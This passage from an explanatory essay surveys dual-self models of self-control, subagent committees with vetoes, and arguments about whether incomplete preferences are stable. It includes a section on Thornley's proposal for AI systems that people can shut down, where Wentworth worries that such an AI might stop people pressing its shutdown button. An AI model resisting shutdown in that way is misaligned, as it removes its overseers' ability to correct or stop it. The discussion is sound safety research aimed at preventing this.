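The earlier self dominates here because it acts first and can limit what the later self does. Its control lasts only until the later self can undo the restriction. If the nightclub has a cash machine that will give her $300, she can withdraw $300 less at the bank, but this fails if she wanted to spend less than $300 in total. Schelling called this art of self-management "egonomics", and it also includes delaying tactics and deals between selves. Klaus Wertenbroch (1998) found that shoppers practise it too, buying tempting goods in small packages even when larger ones are much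 better value.

The nightclub model also predicts that the woman will spend a small cash windfall immediately, because saving it isn't worth the self-control required, but will save part of a large one. Fudenberg and Levine use this to explain a puzzle about risk that the economist Matthew Rabin described in 2000. Many people refuse a bet with equal chances of losing $100 and winning $105. If they would refuse it at any level of wealth up to $350,000, standard theory implies that with $340,000 they would also refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or winning $635,670. In the dual-self model, people compare small bets with the cash in their pockets. Someone with logarithmic utility who would spend the winnings at once refuses the small bet if she is carrying less than $2,100. She compares the large bet with her total wealth and accepts it.

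### Does self-control run out?

Fudenberg and Levine's main evidence for rising control costs comes from an experiment by Shiv and Fedorikhin (1999). Participants memorised a two-digit or seven-digit number, then chose between chocolate cake and fruit salad on the way to another room. When the desserts were in front of them, 63 percent of those remembering seven digits chose cake, compared with 41 percent of those remembering two. When they saw only photographs, the figures were 45 and 42 percent, which was not a significant difference.

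The experiment suggests that mental effort makes temptation harder to resist. But as Fudenberg and Levine acknowledge, it doesn't show that the cost of control rises with the strength of the temptation. A simple multiplier like γ, set higher for people with more to remember, would fit the results equally well. Fudenberg and Levine preferred rising costs partly because psychologists had reported that self-control is a limited resource.

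Those reports concerned *ego depletion*, the idea that using self-control leaves less of it for later. In a typical experiment, participants did something that required restraint, such as not eating tempting food, and then gave up sooner on an unrelated task. Ozdenoren, Salant and Silverman (2006), in *Willpower and the Optimal Control of Visceral Urges*, based an economic model on this idea. Their agent starts with a stock of willpower that shrinks whenever she restrains herself. The model could explain why somebody resists unhealthy food all day and then gorges in the evening.

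Ego depletion has not held up well. When Hagger and colleagues (2016) and Xu and colleagues repeated the experiments with corrections for various sources of bias, they found evidence that the effect was small or absent, though some dispute about methods remains. Muraven (2006) found that merely expecting a demanding task reduced self-control as much as doing one, which would be odd if self-control depended on a resource that tasks use up. These results undermine models in which willpower runs out. They don't undermine the cake experiment, because its participants were still remembering their numbers when they chose, and people may find it hard to do two things at once even if neither uses anything up.

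### Looking for a ruler in the brain

Brain imaging seemed at first to support the idea of separate patient and impatient systems. McClure and colleagues (2004) reported that parts of the limbic system, an evolutionarily old set of brain structures, responded mainly to imminent rewards, while areas of the prefrontal cortex responded to rewards at any delay. Fudenberg and Levine cited this finding to support their model.

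But Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, points out that Kable and Glimcher (2007) contradicted it by finding that all the brain's valuation areas responded to delayed rewards and discounted them at the same rate. Ainslie also notes that animals without a prefrontal cortex can weigh delayed rewards and sometimes commit themselves in advance, as some of the pigeons did.

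There is better evidence for a separate control process. Figner and colleagues (2010) used magnetic stimulation to disrupt the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area at the front and side of the brain, and participants chose smaller, sooner rewards more often. Their valuations of the rewards did not change, so the area may affect which option people choose without changing how much they want it. Hare and colleagues (2009) found signs of a different mechanism. When people resisted temptation, activity in this area accompanied reduced activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is involved in valuing rewards. Figner's result is stronger evidence of cause because the experimenters disrupted the area instead of only recording its activity. In a later study of food choices, Harris and colleagues (2013) found signs that people first filtered their attention and then reduced their response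 to the reward, all within half a second, so both mechanisms may operate.

Precommitment seems to reduce the need for this kind of control. Crockett and colleagues (2013) let men choose between seeing a less attractive erotic image immediately and a more attractive one after a delay of up to ten seconds. When the men waited, the dorsolateral area was less active if they had committed to waiting beforehand.

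These results do not show that the dorsolateral area is a subagent. It could be a module that suppresses impulses without having preferences of its own, in which case something else must determine which impulses it suppresses.

### What motivates the ruler?

Ainslie raises the same problem for planners and long-run selves. If the woman currently values ice cream more than her diet, a planner who makes her refuse it needs an extra source of motivation. Ainslie argues that dual-self models leave this source unexplained. In Fudenberg and Levine's model, for example, he cannot see what keeps the short-run self from taking back control of its own preferences.

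He also doubts that planners and doers can be separate parts with different abilities, because the same interest can play either role. Someone who wants good relationships may have to resist the urge to take revenge on a rival, and here the interest in revenge is the doer. But if they decide on revenge, that interest becomes the planner, since they have to plan patiently and resist the urge to act too soon.

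Suppressing an impulse works only for a while. Ainslie accepts that people can do it by directing their attention elsewhere, as when someone jumping over a puddle ignores an itch. But the woman outside the ice-cream shop will eventually ask herself whether resisting is worth the effort. Her ice-cream interest can also use suppression, by keeping her mind off her diet. Ainslie therefore thinks lasting control requires a personal rule.

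Fudenberg and Levine have a good reply to the charge that their ruler needs a motive of its own. The long-run self values each period just as that period's short-run self does, and adds up those values over time. It refuses the 60 because tomorrow's self will enjoy the 100. Fudenberg and Levine also say the two selves can stand for two subsystems of a single self, so the model does not need an inner ruler with separate goals.

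This explains why a person would want self-control but explains little about how she achieves it. Fudenberg and Levine deliberately leave its exact form open. But their model makes definite predictions, whereas Ainslie admits that self-prediction makes it impossible to predict a unique choice from a person's prior incentives. In their 2011 paper, Fudenberg and Levine could explain most of the data from several experiments on risk using a short-run self with a one-day horizon and a long-run self who discounts the future by 1 to 7 percent a year, but the results on memory load depended heavily on the exact values they chose.

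If the difficulty of self-control depends on the pleasure a person gives up, it is harder to explain why the Orthodox Jews feel no urge to smoke on the Sabbath. Fudenberg and Levine could answer that a cigarette doesn't tempt someone who doesn't regard it as available. Their 2011 paper likewise treats pocket cash as the amount the short-run self feels entitled to spend, regardless of how much is in the wallet. But a woman with $300 in her wallet and a mental limit of $100 still needs a reason to stop at $100. In Ainslie's theory, her reason is that if she breaks the limit tonight, she will have less confidence in it next time.

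## Committees with vetoes, and contracts that remove them

A composite agent can function without a central decision-maker if each of its subagents can veto changes it dislikes. The AI researcher John Wentworth proposed this as a model of people and markets in *Why Subagents?* (2019). In 2023, Wentworth and David Lorell argued that such subagents would bargain away their vetoes and come to act on one utility function. The philosopher Elliott Thornley and the researcher Sami Petersen have argued instead that an agent can keep incomplete preferences without losing anything.

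### Trading by unanimous consent

Wentworth imagines a pizza committee with two members. One wants pepperoni, with or without mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms, with or without pepperoni. Neither objects to swapping a plain cheese pizza for one with either topping, or to adding the second topping. But the first member vetoes swapping a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, and the second vetoes the reverse, so the committee keeps whichever of the two it has.

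Nobody can money-pump this committee. Each swap makes at least one member better off and none worse off so, unlike Alex's computer trades, no series of swaps can return the committee to its original pizza with less money.

Yet the committee has no utility function. Suppose both members also like extra cheese, but not enough to give up a favourite topping for it. The committee will swap a pepperoni pizza for one with pepperoni and extra cheese, but it won't swap either of them for mushroom, or mushroom for either of them. If refusing to swap in both directions meant equal utility, both pepperoni pizzas would have the same utility as mushroom, and therefore as each other, even though the committee prefers the one with extra cheese.

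Wentworth argues that a committee like this can represent any cycle-free preferences over a finite number of options. The construction has three steps.

1. List the options so that whenever the agent prefers one option to another, the preferred one comes later. Such a list exists because there are no cycles.
2. Where the agent has no preference between two options, make at least two lists, so that each option comes later in one of them.
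3. Give each list to a committee member as a ranking. The members now agree about a pair of options exactly when the agent has a preference between them.

The *order dimension* of the preferences is the smallest number of rankings needed to reproduce them. It is one for a complete ranking without ties and two for the original pizza committee. Someone who always wants more toppings but won't trade one for another needs one committee member per topping.

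The construction describes an agent's choices but does not reveal its parts. Kay could not rank a beach holiday against a painting course, so her preferences have an order dimension of at least two, but her mind need not contain a holiday subagent and a painting subagent. Wentworth goes further and bets that a complete scan of a human brain would reveal several optimisers negotiating with each other.

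However, unanimous consent fits some human behaviour badly. When the dieter swaps fruit for cake at eight, her interest in health should, under that rule, have vetoed the swap. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, one reader suggested counting only the subagents strong enough to block a particular decision. The model would then allow her to choose the cake, but it would be closer to momentary dominance, and researchers would need a way to predict which subagents will be strong enough.

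### Wealth as a hidden variable

Wentworth's main example is a financial market. Traders make an exchange only if none of them objects, so a market works like a committee with vetoes. Wentworth argues that a market has no utility function because its choices depend on how wealth is distributed among the traders, which can't be inferred from prices alone.

Suppose a small town buys everything at world prices. Ann spends her money on wine and Ben spends his on bread. The price of gold doubles, Ann sells her gold to Ben, and the price falls back. All prices are now what they were at the start, but Ann is richer and Ben is poorer, so the town buys more wine and less bread. No single utility function over wine and bread straightforwardly explains both sets of purchases. The town also has no preference between the two distributions of wealth, since Ann won't give the money back and Ben wouldn't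 have given it to her for nothing.

Wentworth gives the same treatment to other choices that depend on the past. A traveller might prefer New York to Boston when coming from Washington, but Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia. Wentworth splits New York into two states, one for each route, and the traveller cannot move directly between them.

This again describes outcomes more finely, which explains little without some limit on how fine the descriptions can be. The market example is more convincing because an observer can measure Ann's and Ben's wealth independently of what they buy.

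The AI researcher Nate Soares persuaded Wentworth that this account of markets leaves out contracts, and later published a version of their conversation as *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. If Ann and Ben both dislike risk, they can insure each other before the price of gold moves. Their shares of the town's wealth, and therefore the town's purchases, then depend less on which of them owned gold. With enough such contracts, the hidden variable might stop mattering.

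### The pizza contract

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) make the argument using the example of a pizza they share. They get several random chances to swap it for another pizza, and they accept only if both prefer the new one.

| Utility to | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

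John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. These vetoes can leave them with mushroom more often, and pepperoni less often, than either would like.

They can fix this by signing a contract before any offers arrive. John gives up his veto over swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his veto over swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Together they now rank sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

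Suppose John and David are equally likely to have a mushroom pizza and be offered anchovy, or to have anchovy and be offered pepperoni. With both vetoes in place, David's expected utility is 2 and John's is 1.5. The contract raises David's to 2.5 and John's to 2.

But the simple contract can fail if one offer is much more common than the other. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of having mushroom and being able to swap it for anchovy, and an 80 percent chance of having anchovy and being able to swap it for pepperoni.

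| Arrangement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 20% | 80% | 0% | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0% | 20% | 80% | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| John gives up his veto, and David has a one in four chance of losing his | 0% | 80% | 20% | 2.8 | 1.4 |

David would refuse to give up his veto outright, because that would reduce the chance of anchovy too much. Instead, they agree to a random draw, held as soon as they sign, in which David has a one in four chance of losing his veto. The overall chance of anchovy stays at 80 percent, and the other 20 percent goes from mushroom to pepperoni, which they both prefer to mushroom.

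Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any system that prefers some option B to another option A but ranks neither against a third option C. They call such preferences strongly incomplete. The system adds a preference for C over A with probability p and a preference for B over C with probability q. Raising p makes C more common, and raising q makes it rarer. If setting both to 1 makes C rarer than it was originally, the system can lower q until C is as common as before. If setting both to 1 makes C more common, it can lower p instead. Either way, the only overall change is that some probability moves from A to B.

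Some harmless gaps in the preferences may remain. If the draw leaves David with his veto, the pair still won't swap anchovy and pepperoni in either direction. But both toppings now rank above mushroom and below sausage, so a utility function can give them the same number. Wentworth and Lorell prove that such a function exists whenever preferences are not strongly incomplete. They conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, since the subagents can always gain from another contract, and that only the preferences of a utility maximiser are stable.

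The general proof gives only a ranking of outcomes, not full coherence over gambles, but the randomised contract in the pizza example achieves both. It matches the behaviour of an agent whose utility is two thirds of David's plus one third of John's. This agent values mushroom at 4/3 and both anchovy and pepperoni at 7/3, so it would always swap mushroom for anchovy and would be willing to leave the swap from anchovy to pepperoni to chance. Its utility is a weighted sum like the one in Harsanyi's theorem, but here the subagents have a reason to adopt it.

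A single agent with incomplete preferences might see the contract differently. The contract improves its overall odds but never gives it a pizza that it prefers to the one it would have had otherwise. Depending on the offer, it gets anchovy instead of mushroom or pepperoni instead of anchovy, and it has no preference within either pair.

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent must prefer the gamble with better odds in such cases. Under Stochastic Dominance, an agent must prefer one gamble to another if it offers the same chances of better final outcomes. Under Statewise Maximality, an agent may decline to rank one gamble below another if it is certain that the first won't give it a final outcome it likes less than the second would. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) defend the first principle in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. If they are right, even an agent with no separate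 subagents should prefer the contract's odds to the odds from keeping both vetoes.

### What the contract takes for granted

David and John are far-sighted when they sign the contract but short-sighted when they trade, since they judge each swap only by the pizza in front of them. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that this is odd, and suggest that a far-sighted designer might choose a short-sighted agent's preferences, or that evolution or AI training might have a similar effect. In those cases, however, something outside the committee unifies it, and the subagents don't contract.

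Alternatively, David and John could be far-sighted throughout, valuing a pizza partly for what they could trade it for later. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that a vegetarian will soon offer them sausage for a mushroom pizza. Mushroom is then worth 2.8 to David and 3.2 to John, more than pepperoni is worth to either of them. If the vegetarian never comes, mushroom's value falls back to 1 for David and 2 for John. A contract that ranked pepperoni above mushroom would make them miss a good trade, so they have to agree on a policy that depends on the time and on what they have learned.

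John and David also have to agree about which offers are likely. In the example with the 20 and 80 percent chances, both gain if David's chance of losing his veto is between one in eight and one in two. If David believed the pepperoni offer was 95 percent likely, he would accept at most about a one in ten chance of losing his veto, which is too low for John. They might still reach a deal by betting on their disagreement.

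Even with shared beliefs, David and John may fail to agree. David wants a chance close to one in eight, while John wants one close to one in two. If neither can see the other's utilities, David has a reason to exaggerate his dislike of pepperoni. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under fairly general conditions, two people who bargain with private information will sometimes fail to make a deal that would benefit both, unless an outsider subsidises them.

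Someone also has to enforce the contract. If David loses the draw and has an anchovy pizza when pepperoni becomes available, keeping his promise lowers his utility by one unit. Traders in a market can rely on courts to enforce such promises, but a person's subagents can't. Ainslie's account of personal rules suggests that David might keep his promise anyway to preserve John's trust in later deals. That works only if the situation recurs often enough. Otherwise the committee needs a precommitment that removes David's veto.

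The subagents must also not mind the contracting itself. In the example, each gains only 0.2 units. If John loses more than that by negotiating, or if he dislikes leaving such matters to chance, he will prefer to keep his veto. Similarly, a person might refuse to flip a coin to choose between caring for a sick parent and taking a job abroad, even if flipping it would improve her prospects by every standard she uses.

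Both kinds of offer must also have some chance of arising. If nobody ever offers pepperoni to people with anchovy, David has nothing to give John in return. Irreversible choices are often like this. Two castaways might each want the only seat on a boat, and whoever gives it up cannot be repaid later. In such cases the missing preference may never affect a choice, because the opportunity to act on it never comes.

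Wentworth and Lorell argue that if a market has no single utility function, its traders are missing out on gains, so somebody could arrange the contracts needed to capture them and charge a fee. They ask economists who think most markets are like this why they haven't become rich by doing so. But financial firms already look hard for such fees, so if the gains remain, arranging the contracts probably costs more than it does in the model.

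### Can incomplete preferences last?

Wentworth and Lorell's argument is part of a wider debate about whether capable agents must be coherent. AI safety researchers have often cited coherence theorems, which supposedly prove that any agent that does not maximise expected utility can end up worse off, by its own standards, than it could have been. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examined the theorems usually cited and found that none of them proves this.

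The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states which preferences an expected utility maximiser must have, but it doesn't imply anything about what happens to agents without those preferences. The same is true of similar theorems by Leonard Savage and by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey. Dutch book arguments do concern agents that accept sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem shows that policies that no alternative beats in every case maximise expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

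Money pumps rest on assumptions about how agents choose. The money pump for completeness starts with an option that the agent cannot rank against others. Suppose Kay has booked a seven-day beach holiday. She can swap it for a painting course, and then swap the course for a six-day beach holiday. She cannot rank the course against either holiday, so she might accept both swaps and lose a day at the beach.

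But Kay's preferences don't force her to accept both swaps. Thornley suggests that she never choose anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She may take the painting course, but she must then keep it. This policy never requires her to act against her preferences, because she does not prefer the six-day holiday to the course.

Thornley proves that the policy works generally for agents whose strict preferences are transitive, who know which offers are coming, and who can reason backwards from the last choice. Such an agent gives up an option only if it can later reach at least one outcome that is no worse, so it can then choose something the policy allows. It would have to act against its preferences only if it preferred a forbidden outcome to every allowed one. But a forbidden outcome is worse than the option the agent gave up, so by transitivity every allowed outcome would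 also be worse than that option. This contradicts the condition that at least one reachable outcome is no worse.

The result also matters for the other axioms, because Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences can therefore reject those arguments too. Kay's policy does not require resolute choice, in which an agent carries out an earlier plan even when it now prefers something else, because the policy only settles a matter that her preferences leave open. Gustafsson's argument against resolute choice therefore does not apply to her policy.

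Petersen (2023) developed a more general rule for agents that compare whole plans in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. The agent first discards any plan that is worse than another available plan, and any plan that is exactly as good as a discarded one. It may then choose any remaining plan that was not worse than another remaining plan at an earlier stage.

Suppose the agent has a mushroom pizza. It knows it can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, but not mushroom directly for pepperoni. Wentworth's original committee refuses the anchovy and keeps the mushroom. An agent following Petersen's rule discards the plan that ends with mushroom, because a plan that ends with pepperoni is better. It accepts the anchovy and then either keeps it or swaps it for pepperoni.

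Petersen proves that an agent following the rule never accepts a sure loss or gives up a sure gain that it could foresee. The proof covers agents that reason backwards from their last choice, even when outcomes are uncertain. It also covers agents that make a new plan at every step, as long as the chance of an event does not depend on what they plan to do after it.

The rule protects a single agent with incomplete preferences better than it protects a committee. In the example with the 20 and 80 percent chances, the rule would let the agent always accept anchovy and never swap it for pepperoni. That plan is worth 3 by David's utilities but only 1 by John's, and John can get 1.2 by keeping his veto, so he would need a promise from David before giving it up. A single agent has no other party to make promises to, and Petersen warns against assuming that such an agent is the same as a group of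 subagents.

An agent that follows the rule might still come to act as if its preferences were complete, because every option it turns down can limit what it may choose later. Petersen argues that this does not happen when the agent can foresee its choices. A mule that cannot compare hay with water still has to walk towards one of them. If it walks towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it prefers hay, because it was free to pick either.

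Unexpected options can restrict an agent's later choices, but Petersen proves that this restriction has a limit. Suppose somebody can compare jobs only within the same city, where she prefers higher pay. If there are jobs in five cities, the best-paid job in each city will remain acceptable to her, however many choices she faces. The proof assumes that chance plays no part. Petersen expects the main conclusions to hold without that assumption but has not proved it.

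In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that the rule just moves the completion of the agent's preferences to the start. The agent picks a plan and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. Whether it could have picked another plan makes no difference to the people who have to deal with it.

The question matters in practice because Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to build AI systems that people can shut down. Such a system would have no preference between futures where someone presses its shutdown button and futures where no one does, so it would have no reason to interfere with the button. Wentworth worries that if the system happens to adopt a plan in which the button stays unpressed, it will stop people from pressing the button. Petersen agrees that the choice rule alone does not rule this out, and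 relies on further conditions in Thornley's proposal to prevent it.

Petersen has a good answer to the claim that the agent's preferences are complete in practice. Suppose the agent prefers a seven-day holiday to a six-day one but cannot rank either against a painting course. Offered all three, it will choose the seven-day holiday or the course. An agent that is indifferent between those two could do the same. Now replace the six-day holiday with a slightly longer course that both agents prefer to the original course. The indifferent agent must choose the longer course, but the agent with incomplete preferences might still choose the holiday. A complete ranking can therefore fit any single choice after the fact and still wrongly predict the next one.

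This answer works best when the agent faces a new set of options. It does less to address Wentworth's worry about an agent that already has a plan for all its future choices. Wentworth also suspected that examples with only a few choices make incomplete preferences look more stable than they would be with many opportunities to trade. Petersen replied that the proofs apply to decision problems of any size. Wentworth still asked whether a capable agent in a rich environment would keep refusing to give anything up to move in either direction between two unranked outcomes.

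Thornley's more recent proposal, *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), confines the gaps to pairs of futures that last different lengths of time before shutdown. The agent has no preference between the futures in any such pair. Thornley proves that, given some further conditions, the agent will maximise expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of the different lengths. Such an agent would be coherent in most respects, but the gaps in its preferences would be permanent.

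### Does exploitation push agents towards unity?

None of these proofs shows how likely real agents are to become coherent. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) suggests three ways losses from incoherence might lead to more coherent agents. An agent might notice its losses and reform itself, the people or processes that produce it might favour more coherent versions, or the agent might lose out to coherent competitors.

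Grace gives the example of an assistant program that buys a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a worse membership than the one it had for $5. If the program pursues both a better membership and more money, but weights them differently in different comparisons, it has a reason to change, even though an observer could invent a utility function that favours exactly this series of purchases.

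For Grace, the pressure therefore depends on what happens inside an agent as well as on its behaviour. She imagines two couples, each sitting in a parked car. One couple is happy there. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and each partner blocks the other's plan. Both couples are staying put, but we expect the second to settle their argument eventually and drive off. They are much like Wentworth's committee, and they show why vetoes can be harmful even when nobody is exploiting them.

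By contrast, a single agent that plans ahead using Petersen's rule passes up no gain that it could foresee. An agent that cannot plan ahead may lose something, but if it never learns what it missed, it has no reason to change. The pressure towards complete preferences is therefore likely to come mainly from designers, selection or competition, or from subagents that know they are in a deadlock and trust each other enough to end it.

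In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) doubts that pressure to avoid exploitation would make even very capable AI systems fully coherent. Companies compete fiercely, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Democracies also compete with other states, although their preferences can change with each election. Either such exploitation is rare, or the benefits of these procedures outweigh it.

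Coherence is less beneficial than it may seem. As with Alex, an inconsistency does no harm until somebody exploits it. In practice, exploiters usually rely on lies, force or better information rather than inconsistent preferences, and a coherent agent is vulnerable to all three. If a system is losing money to traders who understand the stock market better, teaching it about the stock market would help more than removing cycles from its preferences.

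Coherence can also be impractical, because finding the choice with the highest expected utility can take too much computation when an agent describes the world in detail. Bales cites the psychologist Keith Stanovich, who suggests that this is partly why many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. People notice more distinctions between situations, so they have more chances to be inconsistent.

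An incoherent agent may not want a coherent successor. Suppose an AI system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and is designing its replacement. It could remove the cycle by making the new system prefer A to C. But the new system would then choose A over C, which its designer considers the worse choice. Grace similarly questions whether an incoherent agent should, by its own standards, want to reform, although she guesses that most would.

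Bales and Thornley differ about incomplete preferences. Thornley asks whether capable agents will decide by maximising expected utility, while Bales asks only whether that is a good model of their behaviour. For that purpose, Bales suspects that the money pump argument for completeness succeeds. Even so, Bales expects only a push towards coherence, strongest in situations that an agent meets often and where others are likely to exploit it. On this view, a trading program might be almost perfectly consistent about the prices of shares it trades every day but quite inconsistent about a merger it considers once.

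Nobody has measured how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Grace's *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) concludes only that there is some. It notes that people still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, but adds that the human case may be a poor guide to AI systems, which might be much easier to modify.

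## Bargaining over goals when utilities and beliefs differ

In the pizza contract, two subagents who agreed about the odds gave up their vetoes and came to act on a weighted sum of their utilities. The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that subagents should generally accept such a merger. Suppose Alice and Bob are subagents who each want only cake and value a second slice as much as the first. They merge into an agent that maximises w times Alice's utility plus 1 − w times Bob's. No value of w makes this agent prefer an even split. If w is above a half, Alice gets all the cake, and if it is below a half, Bob does. If w is exactly a half, the agent is indifferent to how the cake is divided, so a single extra crumb could be enough to make it give everything to one of them.

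### Nash's rule and the second coin flip

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for choosing a fair deal. Let d_A and d_B be the utilities that Alice and Bob get if they fail to agree. They should choose the deal, or the lottery over deals, that maximises the product of their expected gains:

(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B).

Nash proved that maximizing the product of the parties' gains is the only rule that meets four conditions. First, no other deal is better for one party without being worse for the other. Second, parties in identical positions gain equally. Third, ruling out deals that the parties would not have chosen anyway does not change the result. Fourth, changing the zero or the unit of either party's utility does not change the result either, which is useful for subagents because their utilities have no common unit. For example, doubling Alice's utilities doubles every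 product, so the same deal still has the largest one.

Suppose one subagent, Alice or Bob, must get the whole cake, which is worth 1 to whoever gets it, and neither gets any if they fail to agree. Giving the cake to either one produces gains of 1 and 0, so the product is 0. A fair coin flip gives each an expected gain of 0.5, so the product is 0.25. A composite agent that ranks its options by this product therefore prefers the coin flip to either of its possible results. This preference violates the independence axiom, as did the earlier agent's preference for tossing a coin between painting and seeing friends.

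The composite agent also wants to flip again after the first flip. If Alice wins, giving her the cake has a product of 0, while another flip has a product of 0.25. A dealer could keep selling it flips for a tenth of the remaining cake each, and after seven flips less than half the cake would be left.

Defenders of the weighted sum reply that Alice and Bob should make a binding agreement before the first flip. If the coin lands heads, the merged agent permanently gives Alice a weight of 1 and Bob a weight of 0. If it lands tails, the agent does the reverse. Each of them still expects half a cake. The flip is now part of building the agent, and the finished agent has one utility function and no preference for flipping again. But the loser has a strong reason to break the agreement.

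### Bargaining once or every day

The cake example makes the weighted sum look worse than it usually is. If each subagent values cake at the square root of the amount it gets, equal weights produce an even split, because √½ + √½ is about 1.41, while giving one subagent the whole cake produces only 1. Weights of two to one in Alice's favor would give her four fifths of the cake.

Even with linear utilities, a weighted sum can serve both subagents well if it covers many decisions. Suppose a kitchen can bake three cakes for Alice or two for Bob on half of all days, and two for Alice or three for Bob on the other days. It can also divide its time between them. If Alice and Bob apply Nash's rule separately each day, they divide the kitchen's time equally. Each gets 1.5 cakes on half of the days and 1 on the others, an average of 1.25. If they apply the rule once, to a plan for all future days,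 the kitchen bakes only for whoever can have three cakes that day, and each gets an average of 1.5.

An agent with equal, fixed weights would follow this better plan. Bargaining every morning keeps each day fair but wastes cake, because it in effect changes the weights from day to day. Nash's rule weights each party in inverse proportion to what it gains, so Bob's weight is larger by three to two on Alice's good days, and Alice's is larger by the same ratio on Bob's.

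### Agreeing on a procedure

Ngo accepts that the weighted sum works in idealised bargaining but argues it fails under more realistic conditions. Alice and Bob may lie about their utilities, cannot foresee every decision the merged agent will face, and may not keep their promises. Ngo proposes that they remain separate and bargain over a procedure for making later decisions. On this view, which Ngo calls *coalitional agency*, a good procedure is incentive-compatible, meaning each subagent does best by following it honestly.

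Ngo's simplest example is the rule "I cut, you choose". Alice cuts the cake and Bob takes the piece he prefers. She can protect herself by making two pieces that she likes equally, without knowing Bob's tastes or trusting what he says about them. But the result may be wasteful. Suppose Alice wants only the icing and Bob wants only the sponge, and neither knows what the other wants. Alice divides the icing equally and Bob takes the piece with more sponge, although both would prefer a division in which she gets all the icing and he gets all the sponge.

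Ngo suggests combining three procedures for a whole mind. Subagents would form shared beliefs through a prediction market, in which they profit by betting against mistaken odds. They would choose actions by auction, with each subagent bidding for the right to carry out its plan and collect the reward. They would settle values by voting, because no later observation can show which values were right. One voting method is the random ballot, which draws a single subagent's vote with probability proportional to its share of the votes. Subagents have no reason to vote dishonestly, because a vote counts only if it is drawn, and then it alone decides the outcome.

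Ngo presents all this as tentative. Incentive compatibility alone may not do much to identify which groups count as agents, because any procedure that subagents manipulate has an equivalent in which they report their true preferences and the procedure applies their manipulations for them. Economists call this result the revelation principle. A mind with lasting internal conflict may also be hard to predict, a drawback for anyone who wants to build an AI system with stable goals.

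### When subagents disagree about facts

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the weather as well as about what they want. Alice thinks the chance of rain is 10 percent, and Bob thinks it is 90 percent. Both value a holiday at 1 and nothing at 0, but a cake is worth 0.9 to Alice and 0.1 to Bob. A ticket that pays one cake if it rains is therefore worth only 0.09 to each of them, to Alice because she doubts it will rain and to Bob because he cares little for cake.

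A composite agent might average Alice's and Bob's beliefs and utilities separately. It would give rain a 50 percent chance and value a cake at 0.5, so the ticket would be worth 0.25. It would then choose the ticket over a 15 percent chance of a holiday, although Alice and Bob both prefer the holiday lottery. If it instead combined Alice's beliefs with Bob's utilities, it would undervalue the ticket at 0.01 and give it up for a 5 percent chance of a holiday, although both of them would rather keep the ticket.

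The statisticians and philosophers Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that no compromise of this kind works for two expected utility maximisers who differ in both their probabilities and their utilities. If a composite agent has one probability distribution and one utility function, and prefers one option to another whenever both subagents do, its preferences must be identical to those of one of the subagents. The theorem assumes that the subagents agree that at least one prize is better than another, and that the value each of the three agents places on a prize does not depend on the state of the world.

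This happens only when Alice and Bob differ in both their beliefs and their utilities. If they had the same beliefs, they could average their utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and if they had the same utilities, they could average their beliefs. In *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991), the same three researchers allowed the value of a prize to depend on the state of the world, so that an umbrella, for example, is worth more in the rain. They found that a compromise is still possible only under very restrictive conditions.

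The composite agent can avoid the mistake about the ticket by using Alice's beliefs to calculate Alice's expected utility and Bob's beliefs to calculate Bob's. It averages two values of 0.09 and prefers the holiday lottery, as Alice and Bob both do. But it no longer uses one set of beliefs about the weather for every purpose.

### Weights that follow the better predictor

The AI researcher Andrew Critch worked out what such an agent should do when it makes a series of decisions and learns something between them. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties who build a machine to act for both of them. They want a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning one that they cannot improve for either party without making it worse for the other. Critch proves that at each step the machine must choose the action that maximises

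w_A × P_A(o) × E_A[u_A] + w_B × P_B(o) × E_B[u_B].

Here o is everything the machine has observed so far, and P_A(o) is the probability that Alice's original beliefs gave to those observations, given the machine's actions. E_A[u_A] is the utility Alice would now expect from the action. The initial weights, w_A and w_B, stay fixed, but each party's effective weight is its initial weight multiplied by the probability it gave to o. The machine therefore gives more and more priority to the goals of whoever predicts its observations better.

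Critch illustrates this with a cake that may be red or green. Alice is 90 percent sure it is red and Bob is 90 percent sure it is green, but neither cares about the colour. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. If they split the cake equally whatever its colour, each gets 20. If Alice gets the whole cake when it is red and Bob gets it when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

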